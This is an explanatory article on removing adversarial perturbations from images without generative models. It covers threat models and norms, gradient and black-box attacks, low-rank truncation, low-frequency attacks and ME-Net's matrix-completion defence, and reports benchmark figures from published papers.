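# Removing Adversarial Perturbations from Images Without Generative Models

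## What it means to purify an image without a generative model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial purification defences process an image before it reaches the classifier to try to remove any perturbation. Most recent purifiers use a generative model, a neural network that has learned from a large collection of images what images look like. A smaller group of methods, called model-free, works from the image alone.

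The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern that changed every pixel value by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, about 1/255 of the full range. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On its own, the pattern looks like coloured static rather than a gibbon, and GoogLeNet's best guess for it was "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

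Such tiny changes can do this because there are so many of them. A linear unit multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 1/255 and weights of size 0.01, the sum shifts by about 5.9. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015. An adversarial perturbation therefore affects a classifier very differently from random noise of the same size, which matters for any method that treats one as if it were the other.

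### Threat models, norms and accuracy

A robustness figure means little without its threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. Researchers usually limit the size of the change using a distance measure. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) count an attack as successful if the classifier's answer is wrong, the perturbation is no larger than a limit, epsilon, and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

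The distance can be any of several norms. The l∞ (l-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the l0 norm counts the values that changed.

The same perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another, as CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, shows. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual l∞ limit for this dataset, gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.74, an l1 norm of 96 and an l0 norm of 3,072. Changing only one value by 0.5 gives l∞, l2 and l1 norms of 0.5 and an l0 norm of 1. The usual l2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the first perturbation exceeds the l2 limit and the second exceeds the l∞ limit. Each limit allows perturbations that the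 other excludes, so a defence that works under one may not work under the other. On ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger photographs, the usual l∞ limit is 4/255.

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because a weak attack misses perturbations that a better one would find. As Croce and colleagues note, any attack short of the best possible one gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

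### How attackers find a perturbation

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, takes a single step of full size: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

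Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the epsilon limit, moves the image back to the nearest point inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

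PGD can still fail, for instance when the step size is badly chosen or the loss is flat. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks that need no tuning into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Square Attack uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack brought robust accuracy below the reported figure for all but two, and more than ten points below it for 13. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. It suits a fixed, deterministic classifier, and Croce and colleagues warn that it is not designed for defences that run an optimisation on each incoming image, as many purifiers do.

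Square Attack is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker sees the classifier's outputs but not its internals. Some black-box attacks use only the predicted label. Others, called transfer attacks, compute the perturbation on a substitute classifier and then use it against the real one.

A purifier can hinder gradient attacks because it may contain a step with no usable derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original image as though the purifier had changed nothing. This works because a purifier's output is close to its input. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker can use expectation over transformation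 (EOT), which means running the defence several times on the same image and averaging the gradients. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and broke six completely and a seventh in part.

In BPDA, the attacker runs the image forward through the purifier and skips the purifier only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the hard-to-differentiate step in both directions made the attack many times weaker or useless. If the replacement does nothing to the image, using it in both directions means attacking the classifier alone. This is an oblivious attack, and a defense that scores well against it may still fail against an adaptive attack, which targets the whole system, including the purifier. Croce and colleagues note that BPDA can itself weaken against purifiers that run many iterations, so withstanding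 it is also weak evidence of robustness.

### Adversarial training and purification

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for any perturbation within the limit. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network and then trains the network on the resulting images. Training with random noise instead gives little protection. In 2014 experiments on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, the error rate on FGSM examples was 89.4% with ordinary training, 86.2% with random noise and 17.9% with adversarial examples.

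Adversarial training needs a labelled training set, a threat model fixed in advance, and a larger network than clean images alone would require. All its extra computation happens before deployment. Its robustness has also held up. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy in 2017 against PGD with full access to the network, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% with the same access in 2018. The known weakness of adversarial training is that using l∞ examples alone gives only limited protection under other norms.

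Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and processes each image as it arrives. It needs no labels and, in principle, no advance knowledge of the attack's norm, but it adds computation for every image. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, timed three kinds of defence on single CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained classifier took 0.002 seconds, a diffusion purifier took 1.49, and their own Tensor Network Purification (TNP), which fits a chain of small factors to each image from coarse to fine resolution, took 12.39. At those rates, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 20 seconds, about four hours and about 34 hours, respectively.

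Purification also lowers standard accuracy, because there is no way to know which images are perturbed and the purifier has to process them all. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a plain CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels 94.78% of clean images, which falls to 89.02% when a diffusion purifier processes the images first.

### Diffusion purifiers and their training data

Generative purification usually uses a diffusion model, a network trained on images with varying amounts of random noise to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it. DiffPure, the standard method of this type since 2022, first mixes the suspect image with fresh noise, x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a shrinks as the chosen time step t grows. There must be enough noise to drown out the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the subject of the picture. The network then removes the noise step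 by step to produce an image that should resemble the clean one. It fills in lost detail from what it learned in training, which ties the purifier to a dataset. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used one pretrained network for CIFAR-10 and another for ImageNet. When Lin and colleagues put a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 in front of a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 81.86% to 38.09% because the purifier redrew unfamiliar objects as familiar ones.

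A diffusion purifier's score also depends heavily on the attack. Lin and colleagues list DiffPure at 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with the l∞ limit of 8/255. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, list it at 46.88% against an attacker who knows the purifier, with the same limit and the same standard accuracy of 89.02%. They observed that the gradient method used in DiffPure's original evaluation gave much weaker attacks than a newer one based on a shortened denoising run, which probably explains most of the gap. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that exact gradients through a diffusion model take so much time and memory that attackers often use BPDA instead. Huang and colleagues reported 88.67% for their purifier on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, but with only ten attack steps and ten samples per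 gradient. Lin and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 samples in their own PGD test with EOT.

### Three tests for "model-free"

Croce and colleagues use "input purification" to mean any optimisation that alters the input before it reaches the classifier, whether its objective is learned or written by hand. This broad usage is more helpful here than narrower ones, and simple filters also count as purification if their purpose is to remove a perturbation. Some papers draw the line differently. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines purification by its use of generative models, and *Fragile by Design* (2025) puts traditional image filters in a separate category from "adversarial purification".

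Lin and colleagues call TNP model-free because it relies on nothing but the input. Three tests make that exact:

1. No pretrained generator. The purifier contains no network that learned to produce or restore images before this image arrived.
2. No outside data. The purifier consults no image other than the one it is processing.
3. No retraining of the classifier. The classifier works behind the purifier exactly as it did without it.

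A pretrained generator has learned from outside data, so a method that uses one fails the data test as well as the generator test. The separate data test is still useful because a purifier could look up similar patches in an image library without any network. All three tests let through a little outside information because someone has to choose the settings. Lin and colleagues chose TNP's after initial experiments. Those few numbers carry some information, but they are hardly a model of what images look like.

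ME-Net, a 2019 defence that drops random pixels and refills them by matrix completion, is the first hard case. Its reconstruction step uses only the image at hand, but ME-Net also retrains the classifier on reconstructed images, which requires the training set and changes the classifier. Any gain in robustness could come from the reconstruction, the retraining, or both.

A deep image prior is a neural network that starts from random weights and learns to reproduce only the image it is meant to clean. Because it learns nothing from other images, it passes all three tests and, despite its name, is not a generative model in the relevant sense.

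The masked autoencoder, a network that hides patches of an image and fills them in from the visible ones, is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues group it with the deep image prior as an "untrained" network, which is odd because a masked autoencoder normally learns to fill in patches from a whole dataset. Dou and colleagues, for example, define its training loss as an average over many images. A pretrained masked autoencoder fails both the generator and the data requirements, and only one fitted from scratch to the single image would meet them.

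LoRID (Low-Rank Iterative Diffusion), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, falls outside the definition because it uses a pretrained diffusion model, though its name could suggest otherwise. The full version first applies a Tucker decomposition, which needs no training and approximates a block of numbers by a smaller core block and a set of matrices. It then runs repeated short rounds of noising and denoising with the diffusion model.

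The results also suggest that the diffusion model accounts for most of the robustness. Zollicoffer and colleagues mark each configuration that includes the decomposition, and their main CIFAR-10 results are unmarked. They skipped the decomposition on large datasets because of the computation it requires. When they compared the two versions under AutoAttack in the l∞ norm, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 88.39% without the decomposition and 88.12% with it. At 16/255 it was 85.86% without and 86.23% with. The gap was large only at 32/255, four times the usual limit, where accuracy was 69.87% without the decomposition and 78.04% with it, but the two versions also used different numbers of diffusion rounds.

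All six of those figures come from what the paper calls a black-box attacker. That attacker knows the classifier completely and lacks only the purifier, so this is an oblivious attack. The laboratory's own news item, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks*, describes black-box attackers as seeing only inputs and outputs, which is a different threat model. Against an attacker who knew the purifier, the best robust accuracy on the same classifier at 8/255 was 59.14%, with different diffusion settings and a sample of 512 images. (A summary table in the paper has 54.14%, but the 12.26-point gain in its text matches the higher number.)

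In the last case, a generative model can contribute to a defence's score through the classifier's training data, even if the defence contains no such model. TNP passes all three tests. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the l∞ limit of 8/255 is 55.27% when the classifier is an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a common network design). It rises to 72.85% with a classifier of the same design that other researchers had already made robust using 20 million synthetic images. That classifier scores 67.73% without a purifier, so TNP adds about five points. Synthetic training images often come from diffusion models, as Dou and colleagues mention in their survey of adversarial training. Lin and colleagues do not say whether AutoAttack targeted the purifier too or only the classifier, so both TNP figures may reflect an oblivious attack.

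| Method | No pretrained generator | No outside data | No retraining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | Pass | Fail, through retraining | Fail | Only the reconstruction step is model-free |
| Deep image prior | Pass | Pass | Pass | Model-free |
| Masked autoencoder, pretrained | Fail | Fail | Pass | Not model-free |
| LoRID | Fail | Fail | Pass | Not model-free |
| TNP, ordinary classifier | Pass | Pass | Pass | Model-free |
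| TNP, robust classifier | Pass | Pass | Pass | Model-free purifier, but the score owes much to the classifier's extra data |

### The argument for fitting structure

Without a learned model of images, a purifier needs another way to separate the image from the perturbation. The usual argument is that images have structure that adversarial perturbations lack. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, edges continue and textures repeat, so a short description captures most of a picture. On this argument, a method that fits a short description to the attacked image will reproduce the image without the perturbation, and the classifier will then classify the result correctly.

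The analysis of the Tucker step by Zollicoffer and colleagues puts much of this into one inequality. Write x for the clean image, δ for the perturbation and R for the reconstruction:

‖x − R(x + δ)‖ ≤ ‖x − R(x)‖ + ‖R(δ)‖

The term ‖x − R(x)‖ measures how much of the clean image the reconstruction loses, which is small if images have short descriptions. The term ‖R(δ)‖ measures how much of the perturbation survives, which is small if perturbations lack short descriptions. A shorter description generally lets less of the perturbation through but loses more of the image. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the two terms add up to less than ‖δ‖, the size of the original perturbation. This condition is hard to meet because the attacker keeps δ tiny, which is consistent with the finding that the Tucker step helped clearly only at 32/255. The inequality also treats R as a fixed linear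 operation. Real decompositions choose their patterns from the attacked image, so the attacker has some influence over the description too.

Researchers disagree about whether perturbations lack structure. Huang and colleagues find them concentrated in the high frequencies, which carry the fine detail that a short description tends to drop. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations often follow the statistics of the data and behave more like features than noise, so a tensor network fitted in the ordinary way restores them along with the image. The two views may each be correct for different attacks.

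Even a good reconstruction may be misclassified, because an adversarial example is itself very close to the clean image and the classifier still gets it wrong. An attacker who knows the purifier can also search for a perturbation that fits the short description and therefore passes through unchanged.

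## Low rank and why cutting it can remove a perturbation

The simplest way to shorten an image's description is to limit its rank. One colour channel of an image is a matrix, a grid of numbers. The simplest matrices are made from one column of numbers and one row of numbers. The pixel in row i and column j is the i-th number of the column times the j-th number of the row. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of these simple matrices that add up to it. A plain grey square and a set of horizontal stripes both have rank 1. A diagonal line one pixel wide across a 32-by-32 square has rank 32, the highest possible, though to a person it looks no more complicated than the stripes.

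### Truncated SVD

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into such patterns, strongest first:

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a column and each vᵀ is a row. All have length 1, the columns are at right angles to one another, and so are the rows. The singular values σ give the strength of each pattern, and their squares add up to the image's energy, which is the sum of its squared pixel values. Truncated SVD keeps the first k patterns and drops the rest. Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, truncated each colour channel separately, which took less than a second for a 224-by-224 image at any rank.

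By the Eckart–Young theorem, the rank-k truncated SVD of a matrix X is as close to X in the l2 norm as any matrix of rank k or less. The distance between them is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values that truncation dropped. A purifier has only the attacked image, so X includes the perturbation, and the theorem does not guarantee that the result is close to the clean image.

### How much noise truncation removes

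Suppose a 32-by-32 channel has rank 8 and someone adds weak random noise to it. Truncating the result to rank 8 means finding eight patterns in the noisy picture. Noise that shares a column or a row with the image's own patterns only bends them slightly, so it stays. Truncation removes just the noise that shares neither. The image uses 8 of the 32 independent directions for columns and 8 of the 32 for rows, so the removable noise occupies 24 × 24 = 576 of the 1,024 dimensions. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all of them. For an m-by-n image of rank r, the share of the noise energy that survives is therefore about

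r(m + n − r) / (mn) = 8 × 56 / 1,024 ≈ 44%

The l2 norm is the square root of the energy, so the noise shrinks to about 66% of its original size. If a purifier had the clean image's patterns, it would keep only 8 × 8 = 64 dimensions and 6% of the noise energy. Most of the surviving noise gets through because a real purifier has to take the patterns from the noisy image.

This calculation holds only when the noise is much weaker than the image's eighth singular value. The weaker patterns in real images are less protected from noise. *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition* (2018) describes the singular values of real images as decaying exponentially, and points out that a perturbation rotates a pattern more easily when its singular value is close to its neighbours. Under exponential decay, the gaps are narrowest among the weak patterns,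 so those are the easiest to disturb.

An attacker also has no reason to spread a perturbation evenly. If every row of the perturbation is a combination of rows already in the image, or every column a combination of the image's columns, adding it does not raise the rank, and truncation to rank 8 returns the attacked image unchanged. For example, if the image contains one evenly lit row, perhaps from a strip of plain background, an attacker can lighten and darken alternate rows across the whole image, and truncation will remove none of the perturbation.

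How much of a weak perturbation truncation removes depends on this alignment with the image, not on the perturbation's own rank. A rank-1 pattern in a random direction loses 56% of its energy on average, the same as full-rank noise. Rank starts to matter when the perturbation is about as strong as the image's weaker patterns, because truncation keeps the patterns with the largest singular values.

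### Are images nearly low-rank?

The argument for truncation as a defence is that images are nearly low-rank, perturbations lie mostly in the high-rank or high-frequency parts, and the classifier needs only the parts that truncation keeps.

The usual evidence that images are nearly low-rank comes from *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the defence that drops random pixels and refills them. The paper reports how many singular values it takes to capture 90% of an image's energy. The vast majority of images in CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers) needed fewer than 5, while Tiny-ImageNet images, which are 64 pixels on a side, needed about 10.

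Those numbers are low, but 90% of the energy is a loose standard. Suppose a 32-by-32 channel has pixel values that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A flat grey square accounts for 80% of its energy, so much of the apparent simplicity comes from average brightness. The channel's l2 norm is 17.9, and dropping a tenth of the energy produces a change with an l2 norm of 5.7. A perturbation that moves every pixel by 8/255 has an l2 norm of only 1.0. To change the image no more than the perturbation did, truncation would have to keep about 99.7% of the energy, which takes a higher rank. Images are nearly low-rank by the standards of compression, but adversarial perturbations are far smaller than typical compression errors.

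### Rank and frequency

Many papers treat "high-rank" and "high-frequency" as the same thing. Frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. The Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform rewrite an image as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. A low-pass filter keeps only the slow ones.

Jere and colleagues argue that keeping only a k-by-k block of the lowest frequencies leaves a matrix of rank at most k, so a very smooth image must have low rank. But a low-rank image need not be smooth. For example, an image of alternating light and dark rows has rank 1, even though it has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold.

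Such stripes are also hard to remove by truncation. With an amplitude of 8/255 on 32 by 32 pixels, they have a single nonzero singular value of about 1.0. A perturbation that moves each pixel up or down by 8/255 at random has the same l∞ and l2 norms, but its energy is spread over 32 singular values, the largest about 0.35. If the weakest image pattern within the chosen rank has a singular value of 0.7, truncation can keep the stripes in place of that pattern, but it can't do the same with the random perturbation. A low-pass filter would remove the stripes easily, so evidence that perturbations have high frequency is not by itself evidence that truncation will remove them.

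### Where perturbations lie

The strongest support for the premise that perturbations lie in the discarded parts is that truncation defeats some attacks. *TensorShield* (Entezari and Papalexakis, 2022) processed ImageNet photographs with a tensor train, which extends truncation to blocks of numbers with more than two dimensions. PGD with an l∞ limit of 4/255 had cut the classifier's accuracy to 11.10%. Purifying each image separately raised it to 49.75%, and processing images in batches of five raised it to 51.53%. However, these attacks were oblivious, so the result shows only where PGD puts a perturbation when the attack doesn't take the defence into account.

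Even when an attacker has no purifier to evade, perturbations do not always favour high frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every test image and took the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation. The perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies when the classifier had been trained ordinarily, so they were high-frequency only relative to natural images, which concentrate their energy at low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained classifier, their spectrum was much like that of natural images.

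The frequencies that matter also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect the classifier's output. These were the higher frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, but low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet classifiers even before adversarial training, which concentrated them further. Maiya and colleagues call the view of adversarial examples as high-frequency noise a misconception, and blame it partly on experiments that used only CIFAR-10. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers vulnerable at both ends of the spectrum and Tiny-ImageNet classifiers mainly at the low end.

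Recent work has not established that perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies. In their 2025 work on MANI-Pure, Huang and colleagues found that the spectra of clean and attacked images match at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones, by amounts that vary with the attack. This divergence may be due as much to the images as to the perturbations, because clean images have so little energy at high frequencies that even an evenly spread perturbation would stand out there. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) analysed PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and again found less emphasis on high frequencies for an adversarially trained classifier than for an ordinary one.

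A more direct test is to restrict the attack to low or high frequencies and see whether it still works. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this with vision-language models, which take both images and text, at an l∞ limit of 8/255. PGD succeeded on 79% of 400 samples using only low frequencies and on 82% using only high ones.

### Attacks built to be smooth or low-rank

Attackers have deliberately used low frequencies since at least 2018, when Guo, Frank and Weinberger, in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted a standard white-box attack on an ImageNet classifier to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. This left the attacker 2,352 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528, and the attack still succeeded every time. The mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, equivalent to an l2 norm about 1.6 times as large. With only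 588 numbers the attack succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on 56%. The bound given by Jere and colleagues implies that the 2,352-number perturbations have a rank of at most 28 out of 224 in each channel.

Low-frequency perturbations can also get past a preprocessor that the attacker has ignored. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) took the preprocessing steps from the four best defences in a 2017 ImageNet competition and put each in front of the same adversarially trained classifier. They computed their attacks on the classifier alone. Perturbations made from the lowest 18% of frequency components beat unrestricted ones by a wide margin, and they succeeded as often with the winning entry's trained denoiser as without it. Perturbations restricted to high, middle or random frequencies did worse, so having fewer numbers to search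 does not by itself explain the advantage. However, these smooth perturbations are visible at the l∞ limit used, 16/255, and the advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-10.

Two attacks suggest that structured perturbations remain effective. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes its changes in the compressed representation of an image-generating network and decodes them into pixels, which concentrates the perturbation at the lowest frequencies. *Frame the adversary* (2026) reports that attacks confined to structured frequency-based representations can be highly effective even against adversarially trained classifiers.

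Other attacks limit rank directly. Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, wrote each channel of the perturbation as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, then ran PGD on the two factors. The shared dimension of the factors caps the rank. Their results for ordinary classifiers, with ten gradient steps and no purifier, were:

| Dataset and l2 limit | Robust accuracy, rank capped at 10% of the maximum | Robust accuracy, full-rank PGD |
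|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 7.0–8.0% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 1.4–1.7% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the cap limits the perturbation to three patterns per channel. An attack under this limit still fools the classifier on more than nine images in ten. Savostianova and colleagues got essentially the same robust accuracy when they ran ordinary PGD and truncated the finished perturbation. So even when an attack has no rank limit, much of its effect comes from a few patterns.

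*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that perturbations are low-rank. The proof uses the fact that the gradient for each attack step combines at most C fixed directions, where C is the number of classes, which is usually far smaller than the number of pixels. This limits the number of directions, but not the matrix rank of each one. Each direction is a whole image, and a single image of static can have full matrix rank, so the proof does not show that truncated SVD would keep the perturbation.

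In an experiment more relevant to truncation, they rebuilt perturbations from a white-box attack using only the top 20% of singular values. The median l2 norm over 1,000 images was 2.44, about 7% higher than the original attack's 2.27. They also sped up black-box attacks by searching a small space learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. For one such attack on ImageNet, the median l2 norm fell from 11.18 to about 2.7. The learned space limits how many numbers the attacker must search over but does not directly limit the matrix rank.

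Black-box attacks need fewer queries to the classifier when they have fewer numbers to search, and the savings are largest for video. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) treats a video as a four-dimensional block (width, height, colour and time) and uses low-rank perturbations. A 16-frame colour clip of 112 by 112 pixels has 602,112 values, but a rank-1 perturbation of it needs only 243, one list of numbers per dimension. *TenAd* reports higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier attacks on video classifiers.

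These low-rank attacks show that a successful perturbation need not be high-rank, and they suggest that an adaptive attack would have many low-rank candidates to choose from. However, none of them targeted a truncation purifier, and a low-rank perturbation survives truncation only if it shares rows or columns with the image or is strong enough to displace one of the image's patterns.

### What the classifier loses

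Truncation also removes detail that the classifier uses. Jere and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images at every possible rank. For ordinarily trained classifiers, accuracy levelled off only near rank 15 of 32 on CIFAR-10 and near rank 100 of 224 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it rose sharply between ranks 50 and 100, even though the patterns in that range add almost nothing a person can see.

Those ranks are much higher than the ones that capture 90% of the energy, so truncating at them removes little of the noise. For a 32-by-32 image, the noise formula gives 29% of the noise's energy surviving at rank 5 but 72% at rank 15, which leaves the noise at about 85% of its original size. Cutting the rank enough to weaken the noise substantially also removes detail that the classifier relies on.

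The patterns that truncation drops carry information about the class. Jere and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after deleting the three strongest patterns from each. It scored 28% on normal test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Yin and colleagues got more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet from a classifier given only the high frequencies of each image, which look nearly blank to a person.

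Retraining on low-rank images recovers much of the lost accuracy. A network that Jere and colleagues trained on rank-5 CIFAR-10 images scored 91.54% on normal test images, against 95.21% for one trained on full images. The strong patterns are therefore nearly sufficient for CIFAR-10, but an ordinary classifier has learned to use the weak ones as well, and a model-free purifier has to leave that classifier unchanged. Training on low-rank images did little for robustness on CIFAR-10. Targeted PGD with full access to the network and an l∞ limit of 4/255 succeeded 99.27% of the time, compared with 99.93% against the network trained on full images. On ImageNet, rank-30 training lowered the attack's success rate from 95.87% to 73.19%, but it also lowered standard accuracy from 78.35% to 69.07%.

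Adversarially trained classifiers seem better suited to truncation. In the same measurements, they were more than 20 points more accurate than ordinary classifiers on low-rank images, although less accurate on full images. But Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations for these classifiers lie at low frequencies, and a perturbation confined to the lowest frequencies has low rank.

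## Dropping pixels and filling them in by matrix completion

Truncated SVD always produces the same output for the same image, so an attacker can work out in advance which perturbations will survive it. In ME-Net, Yang and colleagues add randomness by dropping pixels and then refilling them with matrix completion, a set of methods for recovering a low-rank matrix from some of its entries. Recommendation systems use the same methods to predict how people would rate films they have not seen.

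### How ME-Net works

A CIFAR-10 image has three colour channels of 32 by 32 pixels. Yang and colleagues place them side by side to make one matrix with 32 rows and 96 columns. The defence then has four steps:

1. Masking. A random mask keeps each entry of the matrix with probability p and sets the others to zero.
2. Completion. An algorithm estimates a full low-rank matrix from the entries that the mask kept.
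3. Training. Every training image goes through masking and completion ten times, with ten values of p spread over a range such as 0.4 to 0.6. The classifier learns from scratch on all the reconstructions.
4. Use. An incoming image gets one random mask, with p in the middle of the training range, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

Completion is possible because a low-rank matrix has few free numbers. For example, if a 2-by-2 matrix has rank 1, its first row is 1, 2, and its second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. An m-by-n matrix of rank r has r(m + n − r) free numbers, which is 615 for a 32-by-96 matrix of rank 5. A mask that keeps half the entries leaves 1,536, usually more than enough to fill in the rest. At rank 15 there are 1,695 free numbers, more than the mask leaves, so the kept entries no longer determine the image. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers start to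 lose accuracy below about rank 15, which helps explain why ME-Net trains its own classifier.

### Three completion algorithms

Ideally, the algorithm would find the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the kept entries, but no efficient method is known for doing this in general. Nuclear-norm minimization replaces the rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, with the nuclear norm, which adds them up:

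minimize ‖M‖∗ subject to Mᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ for every kept entry (i, j)

Here X is the masked image, M is the reconstruction and ‖M‖∗ is its nuclear norm. This problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Solving it is still slow, taking about one second per CIFAR-10 image on an ordinary processor.

Soft-Impute turns the constraint into a penalty:

minimize ½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + λ‖M‖∗, with the sum over the kept entries

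The algorithm starts with a guess for the missing entries, computes the SVD of the filled-in matrix, and subtracts λ from every singular value, setting any negative results to zero. It then takes new guesses for the missing entries from the resulting matrix and repeats these steps until the guesses settle. A larger λ gives a simpler image that matches the kept pixels less closely.

Universal singular value thresholding (USVT) needs only one pass. It leaves the missing pixels at zero, computes the SVD and discards every singular value below a threshold. The standard version then divides the result by the fraction of pixels kept, to make up for the brightness lost to the zeros.

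### What masking does to a perturbation

Yang and colleagues start from the idea that a perturbation works because it is carefully arranged. Deleting pixels at random should break that arrangement and leave something closer to ordinary noise. Deletion also damages the image, but matrix completion can restore the image's global structure. Truncation, by contrast, is usually justified by assuming that perturbations have little structure to begin with.

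Masking disrupts the perturbation's arrangement less than this suggests. In the earlier example of a linear unit, a coordinated change shifted the sum by about 5.9. If a mask deletes half the inputs at random, the change still shifts the sum by about 2.9, because the remaining changes all push it in the same direction. The image's own contribution also halves, so the perturbation is as strong relative to the image as before. Deleting part of a perturbation does not make the rest random, though masking may have other disruptive effects in a deep network, which is not linear.

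The kept pixels are also perturbed, so an algorithm that completed the attacked image perfectly would return the attacked image. Like truncation, completion removes only the part of a perturbation that a low-rank matrix fails to fit. The mathematical guarantees for completion assume that the errors in different entries are independent, but an attacker has no reason to make them independent.

Masking changes the image far more than the attack does. For an image whose pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, setting half the entries to zero changes it by about 22 in l2 norm, compared with at most 1.74 for an attack at the usual l∞ limit. Completion has to repair most of this damage, or the classifier has to learn to tolerate it.

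### The original results

Yang and colleagues tested several versions of ME-Net on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit of 8/255. The versions below used a ResNet-18 classifier, a common mid-sized network, without adversarial training. The transfer attack ran PGD on a separately trained copy of the network, while the oblivious attack used the real classifier's weights.

| Share of pixels kept in training | Standard accuracy | Transferred PGD, 40 steps | Oblivious PGD, 40 steps | BPDA, 100 steps |
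|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 94.9% | 91.3% | 82.9% | 23.5% |
| 60–80% | 92.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 35.1% |
| 40–60% | 89.2% | 70.9% | 76.4% | 41.6% |

An undefended classifier had a standard accuracy of 93.4% and fell to 0.0% under both transferred PGD and PGD with full access.

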